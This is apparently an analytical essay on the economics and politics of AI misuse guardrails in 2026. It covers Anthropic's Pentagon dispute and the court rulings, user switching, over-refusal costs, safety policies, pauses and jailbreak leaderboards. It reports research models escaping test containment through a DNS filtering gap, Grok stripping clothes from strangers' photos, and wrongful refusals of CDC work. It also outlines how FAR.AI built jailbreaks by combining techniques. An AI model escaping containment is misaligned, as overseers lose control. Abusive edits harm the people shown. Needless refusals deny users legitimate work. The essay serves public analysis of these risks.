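Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that the Pentagon had accepted red lines similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. It also said the models would run only in the cloud, with safety filters that OpenAI controlled. But the contract allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, so the strength of the limits depended partly on what the law already prohibited.

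Amodei, who had just lost a customer to OpenAI, called its protections "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. If OpenAI does run its own filters, it has kept a technical control that Anthropic lacked over Claude Gov, where the contract was the only barrier to banned uses. Outsiders can't tell which arrangement would prevent more harm without seeing the full contract and knowing what the filters block.

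Competition weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth told it that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. If every leading provider had insisted on the same terms, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to force a company to comply.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the two supply chain laws send challenges to different places. The courts reached opposite results.

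| Date in 2026 | Court | Law at issue | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Law on national security systems, and the Constitution | Suspended the label, Trump's order and Hegseth's order |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Supply Chain Security Act | Left the separate exclusion under this law in force |
| 27 August | Federal trial court, San Francisco | As in March | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
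| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Supply Chain Security Act, and the Constitution | Upheld the exclusion by two votes to one |

In March, Lin rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. The appeals court was more reluctant to intervene. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called that decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced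 AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

#### The government's case

A commander has good reason not to plan an operation around a tool that may refuse to work. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed. He pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had recently disagreed over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing operation abroad.

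Michael also complained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. If that account is accurate, an officer might have had to phone a software company during an attack. There is also a democratic argument, since voters choose the people who command the military but can't vote out Amodei.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted that the Pentagon "may choose its contractors" and negotiate its own terms. It objected to the use of a law against sabotage when the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier.

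Lin found little evidence that anyone feared sabotage. The Pentagon had approved Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of checks, and the contract already included both bans. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. The dispute over the foreign operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software supplier. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

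#### Why the rulings differ

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. Lin applied the law that mentions an "adversary", while Katsas applied the one that covers "any person". Katsas read its verbs broadly, so that "manipulate" could mean to control a product skilfully and "deny" could mean to decline to allow something. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the risk depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

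The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She cited a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

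The order of events gives each judge some support. Hegseth's January memo required an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract before Anthropic became a public example, so the Pentagon would probably have ended the contract over the two bans alone. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes the ultimatum as the execution of an existing strategy. But a disagreement over terms doesn't explain why Hegseth told a company that supplies the army to stop using Claude in its unrelated civilian business. The appeals court upheld Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is narrower than the boycott he announced.

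Judge Karen Henderson, the dissenter, thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, fears the same result. The majority's reasoning could also apply to refusals trained into a model, because Katsas relied partly on those. A provider that wants government work would then have a reason to remove guardrails before anyone asks.

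On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

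### How consumers reacted

OpenAI's deal with the US Department of War angered many of its users. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store the same day.

The table shows how each measure changed from the previous day.

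| Measure | Friday 27 Feb | Saturday 28 Feb | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, US downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT, US daily users | not published | −13% | −5% |
| Claude, US downloads | +37% | +51% | not published |
| Claude, US daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| Claude, subscription revenue in the app | +28% | +25% | not published |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and revenue from in-app subscriptions grew by 60%. On 2 March, Claude passed ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time.

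ChatGPT's losses look smaller in context. Its downloads had jumped on Friday, so after two days of decline they were only about 6% below Thursday's level. The fall in daily users on Saturday may partly reflect the weekend, when fewer people use a chatbot for work or school. Lee also reports that ChatGPT's US daily users were down just 2% from the previous week.

The 295% figure is usually compared with Sensor Tower's "usual" figure of 9%, which is the average daily change in uninstalls over the previous 30 days, not the share of users who delete the app. Average daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March are a steadier measure, and were three times the average for the previous 30 days. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of people who deleted the app, but if one user in 1,000 normally did so each day, tripling that rate for four days would remove an extra 0.8% of users.

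Claude's gains started from a small base, as ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger. If that ratio also held in the United States, the 27% increase in Claude's daily users over three days would equal less than half a percent of ChatGPT's daily users.

#### Other reasons to switch

Claude was already climbing the App Store rankings before Hegseth's ultimatum on 24 February. It ranked 124th on 28 January, and Lee's figures imply that it had gained about a hundred places by 22 February. Anthropic had run Super Bowl commercials on 8 February that mocked adverts in chatbots. It had also released several products for businesses, and a feature that made switching easier by letting people import what another chatbot remembered about them. Climbing the last twenty or so places takes far more downloads than climbing the first hundred, so the dispute probably contributed a lot to Claude's rise,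 but people were already talking about the app.

Some users were reacting to politics. Axios found people on social media who justified leaving ChatGPT by citing a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump group. After Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", downloading Claude was also an easy way to oppose him. Gemini's US downloads rose 9% a day over the same two days, compared with a usual 2%, although Google had played no part in the dispute, so some people may have wanted any alternative to ChatGPT.

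Even users who did care about the restrictions may have been protecting themselves rather than strangers. One of Anthropic's two bans concerned surveillance of Americans, which could target any American customer. The other, on autonomous weapons, more clearly concerned harm to others. Neither ban resembles a filter that stops a criminal from using AI to attack a hospital, so a weekend of heavy App Store downloads doesn't show that consumers would reward such a filter.

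OpenAI claimed to have kept similar limits, which gave users who believed the claim little reason to switch over guardrails alone. Those who left may have doubted the limits, admired Anthropic for refusing under threat, or disliked any deal with the Pentagon.

Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March. A customer who leaves for a week and then returns costs OpenAI very little, so it would be more useful to know how many people who cancelled that week were still paying for another service six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic could work this out from their billing records. Anthropic's revenue kept rising through the autumn, but probably mostly for reasons unrelated to the February dispute.

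### What business buyers ask for

Large organisations have more bargaining power than individual subscribers, and they can put their demands in a contract. The US government is a demanding buyer. Its agencies have approved Anthropic for secret work and certified Claude to the highest level of cloud security for unclassified data. Each time Anthropic offers the Pentagon a new model, the Pentagon and the cloud companies test its security, then give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people.

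These checks protect the buyer. They can show whether the model leaks the Pentagon's data or makes mistakes in the Pentagon's work, and a provider that wants the contract has to fix such problems. Businesses want similar assurances, which fits the supply-chain model's prediction that a provider will invest in safety that saves its customers money. None of this testing covers whether another customer could use the same AI model to commit a crime, such as robbing a bank.

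Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers if a copyright owner sues them over the output of its AI products, but only if they keep Microsoft's guardrails and content filters switched on. A contractual promise like this can get customers to use guardrails. It works here because copyright owners are third parties who can identify the copying and afford to sue.

Nobody offers a comparable promise to the victims of a break-in. A business customer would have little reason to pay for one, since the hospital would not normally sue a company for using the same model as the attacker.

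Some buyers want a provider to stay out of trouble more than they want any particular guardrail. Trade associations told Lin's court that the ban on Anthropic had frozen partnerships and forced their members to rebuild products for the government. A contractor affected by the ban might now prefer a provider that is less likely to refuse a customer's demands on principle. It might also keep two providers ready, which would make every provider easier to replace and less able to refuse those demands.

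Many programmers use AI models through OpenRouter, a service that lets them switch easily between providers, so its usage figures give a rough idea of what buyers choose when they can switch. Axios reported that the most used model on OpenRouter in February 2026 came from MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fifth, and twelve models ranked ahead of OpenAI's. The popularity of an open-weight model suggests that guardrails were not these buyers' main concern.

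However, OpenRouter's customers are not typical. They have chosen a service designed for comparing models, so they probably care more than average about price. Banks and hospitals tend to buy directly from a provider or through a cloud company. Surveys that ask executives to rank safety, price and capability have a different weakness, because an executive can rank safety first without paying for it. A provider's sales records would be more informative, particularly records of deals it lost because a rival's model was cheaper, more capable or less restricted.

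### What over-refusal costs

The CDC, the US public health agency, ran into over-refusal in 2025 when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency studies dangerous diseases, so it asks questions that guardrails against biological weapons are built to stop. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the service to the agency's work.

The refusal annoyed a few health officials, but Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. A year later, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident as evidence that Claude could not be trusted. The D.C. Circuit then gave past refusals to government users as one reason for upholding Anthropic's exclusion from the largest military buyer in the world. Few commercial customers would go that far, but any buyer that depends on a model may remember when it stopped working.

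Wrongful refusals also affect large customers more than small ones. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers, someone who sends 100 harmless messages a month has about a 5% chance of getting a wrongful refusal. A business that sends a million would get around 500, and each may interrupt an automated process that nobody is watching. In practice, refusals are also concentrated in fields such as biology and security, so the average understates the problem for the companies most likely to complain.

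A provider can sell such customers a separate version, which lets it keep strict guardrails on the public one without losing its best-known buyers. Anthropic did this for national security agencies with Claude Gov, and does it for vetted security and biology researchers by separating Fable from Mythos. The approach is less useful to a small security company that can't handle the paperwork.

No provider has published how much revenue it loses to over-refusal. Anthropic could estimate its own loss from the August update that loosened Fable 5's biology filters. If biology companies increased their spending after the update by more than comparable customers in other fields, the difference would measure the revenue lost to the stricter filter. The estimate would leave out customers who had already moved to a competitor and never noticed the change. It would still be much better than counting complaints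 online, where a few annoyed programmers can seem like many.

### Worry and willingness to pay

Most Americans say they are uneasy about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults hold this view, while only 8% think AI is developing too slowly. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), Our World in Data draws that conclusion from five surveys. It also cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

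These polls don't measure how much customers would pay for a safer model. Someone worried about AI may still use whichever chatbot writes the best cover letter. They may also reasonably think that their $20 a month can't change the risk of a catastrophe, and that safety is the government's job. Such a person would vote for strict rules but refuse to pay extra for the same protection. Polls are therefore better evidence of pressure on legislators than of customer pressure on providers.

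People's behaviour can differ greatly from their stated concern for privacy. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) offered some MIT students a free pizza for their friends' email addresses. The offer made students much more likely to share the addresses, even if they had said they cared about privacy. Much of the loss of privacy fell on their friends, just as much of the harm from AI misuse falls on people other than the customer.

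Economists can better estimate how much people would pay for a feature by running a choice experiment. They show people pairs of products that differ in several ways, including price, and ask which one they would buy. Suppose one chatbot costs $20 a month and an otherwise identical one, with independently tested misuse filters, costs $25. If half the people choose each, the typical person values the tested filters at about $5 a month. Varying the price, speed and refusal rate across many pairs lets economists estimate the value of each feature separately. People tend to say they would pay more than they actually would, so the most convincing experiments make them spend real money.

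*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) describes a laboratory experiment, not about AI, in which participants bought and sold a product for real money. Sellers could make the product cheaply, which took money from a third person who had no say in the sale, or pay more to avoid most of that harm. Many Swiss buyers were willing to pay extra for the less harmful version, even when competition among sellers increased. The harmful version was significantly more common in China than in Switzerland. In both countries, people showed less concern for the third person when trading than when making a similar choice outside a market.

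The results are consistent with some customers paying for the safety of strangers, and a provider with a good reputation might charge them for it. But the experimenters told the laboratory buyers how much harm each version would do, and people choosing a chatbot don't have that information. A subscriber comparing Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini sees the price and any refusals, but has almost no way to see the attacks that a filter has stopped.

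## What companies' own policies and decisions reveal about their motives

Since a subscriber can't see the attacks a filter stops, most public knowledge of guardrails comes from the companies that build them. The largest developers publish frontier safety policies, which describe the dangerous capabilities that require stronger guardrails, and their executives explain major decisions in essays and blog posts. Outsiders can learn from these documents what a company promised and when, but much less about why, because a company that cared about strangers would publish much the same policy as one that only wanted to appear to.

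Amodei conceded part of this in September 2026. He said that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights that line. A document is better evidence of motive when it records a decision that cost the company money or a change that made the company look worse.

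### Who decides when guardrails get stronger

The table compares what triggers stronger guardrails against misuse at five American companies and who has the final say. It draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*.

| Company and version | Trigger | Who decides |
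|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | A designated officer approves releases, and the board approves changes to the policy |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability requires guardrails before release, and "Critical" capability requires them during development too | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee |
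| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model reaches a "critical capability level", for example in weapons or hacking | An internal governance body |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model would give significant help towards a catastrophic attack | Senior leaders, after an internal review |
| xAI, August 2025 | No capability trigger for its main target, which is to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted test questions | Employees responsible for each risk |

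No outsider can veto a release under any of these policies. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends guardrails, and the company's leaders can reject the recommendation. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, before changing the company's policy, but it doesn't need the trust's consent. An executive who wanted to release a model with weak filters would therefore mainly have to persuade colleagues.

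Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none specifically for hacking, so it can't easily explain Fable 5's broad cybersecurity filters. OpenAI's framework does cover hacking. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, rated the company's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had used that rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards.

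Some company documents exist because the law requires them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. This separation helps researchers, because current law can't explain a guardrail that appears only in the voluntary document. It may also let companies weaken the voluntary document without violating the one that California can enforce.

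### Promises that depend on competitors

Keeping a promise to hold back a dangerous model costs a company revenue if a rival releases a similar one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting development among the elements they share. Several companies included exceptions that let them set aside such commitments.

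Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) keeps a footnote, added in October 2024, under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The rationale is that Anthropic's model would then add little risk. If it did lower them, Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its use of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

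In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Meta's policy could have a similar effect without such a clause. Its highest risk level applies to a model that would "uniquely" enable an attack, so a rival's release could lower a Meta model's rating.

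The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for a single company, because a filter on its model prevents little if criminals can already use an equally capable model without one. But if every company reasons this way, guardrails may fall towards the level of the least careful developer. An open-weight release could weaken guardrails at every hosted provider at once.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause development even if rivals did not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the company had previously committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) gives three reasons for the change: tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the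 strictest requirements alone. Anthropic told *Business Insider* that the decision reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost.

The new policy almost reverses the old footnote. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations: if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong protections and it doesn't yet match them. Without a clear lead, it doesn't have to delay if even one competitor lacks strong protections, although an April 2026 revision clarified that it may still choose to.

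Critics saw this as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders concluded AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. He thinks *The Wall Street Journal* oversimplified when it blamed competitive pressure, but says its account "doesn't seem wrong".

Anthropic kept its biological filters, though, and still promises classifiers at least as strong as its first ones, whatever its rivals do. By February it had run such filters for nine months and described the costs as reasonable. By contrast, keeping the open-ended promise to stop, which Anthropic abandoned, could have lost the company its place in the market. Anthropic's values may well explain why it built the filters, but competition seems to have limited how much it would promise to give up for those values.

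### Guardrails that came before any victim sued

Anthropic activated its strongest biological protections in May 2025, although no victim had sued a provider over a biological attack. The company attributes the decision to its own policy, and says staff had to develop more accurate classifiers for inputs and outputs to comply with it. This explains how the policy led to the classifiers, but not why Anthropic adopted the policy.

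Expected regulation is a plausible reason for the filters. The EU's duties for the most capable models began three months after the filters did, and Anthropic could anticipate them. American law is a less plausible reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026) includes a detailed plan for the filters dated 15 October 2024, about two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's liability bill. The veto would have given a company responding only to American legal risk a reason to slow down.

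Concern for reputation could also explain the filters, because a provider might not survive a biological attack traced to its model. But this concern gives every provider a similar reason to act, and it doesn't determine how much evidence a company waits for. Anthropic acted before it knew that its models were dangerous. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and newer models appeared before each trial ended. A company that wanted to delay the filters could have used that ambiguity as an excuse.

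Recruits drawn to one company's mission can put commercial pressure on its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and calls the process a "Race to the Top".

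Amodei gives no figures, and he has an interest in this account because it justifies building powerful AI to influence others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic with similar policies, but expected regulation could also explain that. Recruitment records could help separate the two explanations. Amodei's account would look much stronger if candidates who rejected a company cited its weak filters and the company then improved them without any new law.

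A public target may also push a company to finish work it might otherwise postpone. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. No customer or court had asked for this, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success.

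Providers have more commercial and political reasons to build cybersecurity filters than biological ones. Their customers are often victims of hacking, and a bank that buys Claude doesn't want criminals to use Claude against it. National security officials also care about hacking, and the June export controls showed that they can impose restrictions. But providers also have more to lose from making cybersecurity filters too strict, because programmers are among their best customers.

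### Pauses and delays in 2026

A pause that delays launches is harder to dismiss as public relations than a policy is. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced two delays at Anthropic. One was a recent pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes this passage and Amodei's admission that the pause had pushed back some launches.

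The second delay was to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic moved the start for its next model from November to January, mainly to make the model safer and protect it from theft. Theft could lead to misuse because a thief could run the model without the provider's filters. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more powerful models to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

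Amodei said no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces Amodei's argument that six weeks is a long time when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also wary of such pauses in its own policy, because careful developers who stop alone may let careless ones set the pace.

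There are good reasons for scepticism. Anthropic's *Announcements* page records that the company began presenting its planned share offering to investors on 10 November. That month's elections had produced a Democratic House majority whose leader had promised to regulate AI. A company in that position benefits from looking careful, and Amodei used the same essay to propose a law. Waiting for better filters may also have been less damaging to the company than another forced shutdown like the one in June. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

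A delay can badly hurt a company's business and still make the world little safer, so the forecast is better evidence of a delay's benefit than of the company's motive. The timing is more troubling, because Anthropic weakened its promises in February, when it thought politicians had lost interest in safety, and accepted delays in November, when voters and Congress were pressing for rules. But several companies' models had broken into real systems during tests that summer, which could have worried Anthropic's staff regardless of the politics.

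#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down twice after its own failures. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused some training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the incident involving Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, compared with the roughly 1% that Anthropic reported for its newer misuse classifiers.

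TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September another research model escaped containment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and that OpenAI's mechanism for stopping it failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards the company now uses from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that frontier training now runs without an internet connection and that monitoring automatically stops a job if the model gets online. A central control can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures match the September failure so closely that the failure very probably prompted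 them.

Most of these measures limit what a model does by itself during development, so they are only indirect evidence about guardrails against misuse by customers. OpenAI also had a legal reason to act, since eight states cited the Hugging Face incident in their October lawsuits and a hacked company could sue as well. Sceptics can point to a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

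OpenAI now wants its competitors to face the same limits. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safeguards before they continue certain kinds of training. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has also said that its pause hurt it competitively and that a company holding back alone can fall behind. A company may sincerely want such rules for safety and also want them to slow its rivals.

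### When restraint looks like a cartel

American antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to adopt the obvious solution of agreeing to slow down together. The law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If several providers agreed to withhold their best models until their filters improved, customers would have less choice and perhaps higher prices, just as in an ordinary cartel. Customers who sued over such an agreement and won could collect three times their losses.

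Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their professional body should be able to forbid competitive bidding because competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Informal encouragement from officials doesn't guarantee protection either, so even a White House accord may leave companies open to antitrust claims.

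On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately, so the subscribers will have to show more than similar behaviour. For example, Anthropic would not be making an agreement merely by delaying a model because its own filters were weak.

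Public promises that depend on what rivals do are harder to classify. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay in some cases if all its competitors have strong protections. Anthropic makes this promise alone, but a plaintiff could try to present it as an invitation to cooperate. The company's lawyers may therefore prefer vague commitments even if its safety staff want precise ones.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, whereas Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust specialists who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could give companies cover to discuss prices or launch dates. Guidance could make clear that they may share new jailbreaks or test methods, which usually poses much less risk to competition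 than an agreement to delay products.

Providers hesitate to coordinate because of antitrust law, but the law doesn't stop any of them from improving its own filter. A company that blames the law for weak guardrails therefore needs to show that stronger ones required an agreement with other providers.

### Do outside graders change anything?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI a D and Meta a D−. Weeks later, xAI's chatbot, Grok, began editing photos of strangers on X to remove their clothes. xAI had also received a D in the previous edition, so poor grades had not led it to build a filter that would block such edits.

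There appears to be no public case in which a company strengthened a misuse guardrail because of a bad grade. The clearest response to the grades may be a change in disclosure. The index's July 2025 edition recommended that Anthropic publish its full whistleblowing policy, and by March 2026 the company had a public policy for reporting violations of its safety rules. Publishing a document takes little effort and improves the next grade, while a better filter takes longer to build and its effect is hard for graders to measure.

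The institute also criticises companies outside the index. In November 2026 it condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic announced its training delay later that month. The criticism may have added to the pressure, but the company was probably already reconsidering the date, because it had planned to start training in November.

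Voluntary commitments give outsiders specific promises to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security could still get zero.

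Companies also report on themselves. Before the 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an update on how it was meeting its earlier summit commitments. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These admissions make its other reports somewhat more believable, but they concerned small lapses that Anthropic judged harmless. News of larger failures often comes from outside the company. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had never given its team for controlling very advanced AI the fifth of its computing power that it had publicly promised.

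Embedded evaluators could find such failures sooner. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture also have evaluators inside Anthropic. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, under which it can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

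METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report shows why this access matters. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models' own misbehaviour was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. Unpublished examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An index based on public documents could not have found this. The review may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to delay training the following month, but it covered misaligned models and didn't test whether a criminal could get past the misuse filters.

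Anthropic invited these evaluators, so it deserves some credit for accepting criticism. But an evaluator that depends on an invitation may worry about losing it. A law that guaranteed access would remove this worry and also cover companies that would never volunteer.

### What companies tell investors

Lying in a prospectus can cost a company more than lying in a safety policy. American buyers of newly issued shares can sue over a seriously misleading statement in the registration documents, and the company may be liable even if it didn't mean to deceive them.

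The risk section is still weak evidence of motive, because a company gains legal protection by warning about everything. If criminals later misuse Claude, Anthropic can say it warned investors. SpaceX's warning that investigations into Grok could shut the company out of some markets is more useful, because it links a guardrail failure to a specific loss. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta also publish risk disclosures, but AI misuse is one of many risks in their much larger businesses.

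Investors could learn more from figures such as spending on filters, sales lost to over-refusal, or the cost of a delayed launch. These would help show whether a company spends more on guardrails than its expected legal and commercial losses justify. Anthropic has some legal freedom to spend more than that because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh its stated mission against shareholders' profits. They don't have to put the mission first, and shareholders who dislike an expensive safeguard can still vote against them or sell their shares.

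## Tests of guardrails on hosted and open-weight models

Outsiders can test a company's filters by attacking them, even though they can't see what the company spends on them. If market and legal pressure is why companies build guardrails, the companies under the most pressure should do best in these tests. Their guardrails should also be strongest against the harms that lead to lawsuits and investigations.

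### The same attacks on four providers

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tried the same jailbreaks on the leading models of four providers. The requests asked for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons. FAR.AI built the jailbreaks by combining 67 simple techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

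A jailbreak qualified as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one area, so an occasional bad answer didn't count against a model.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
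| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

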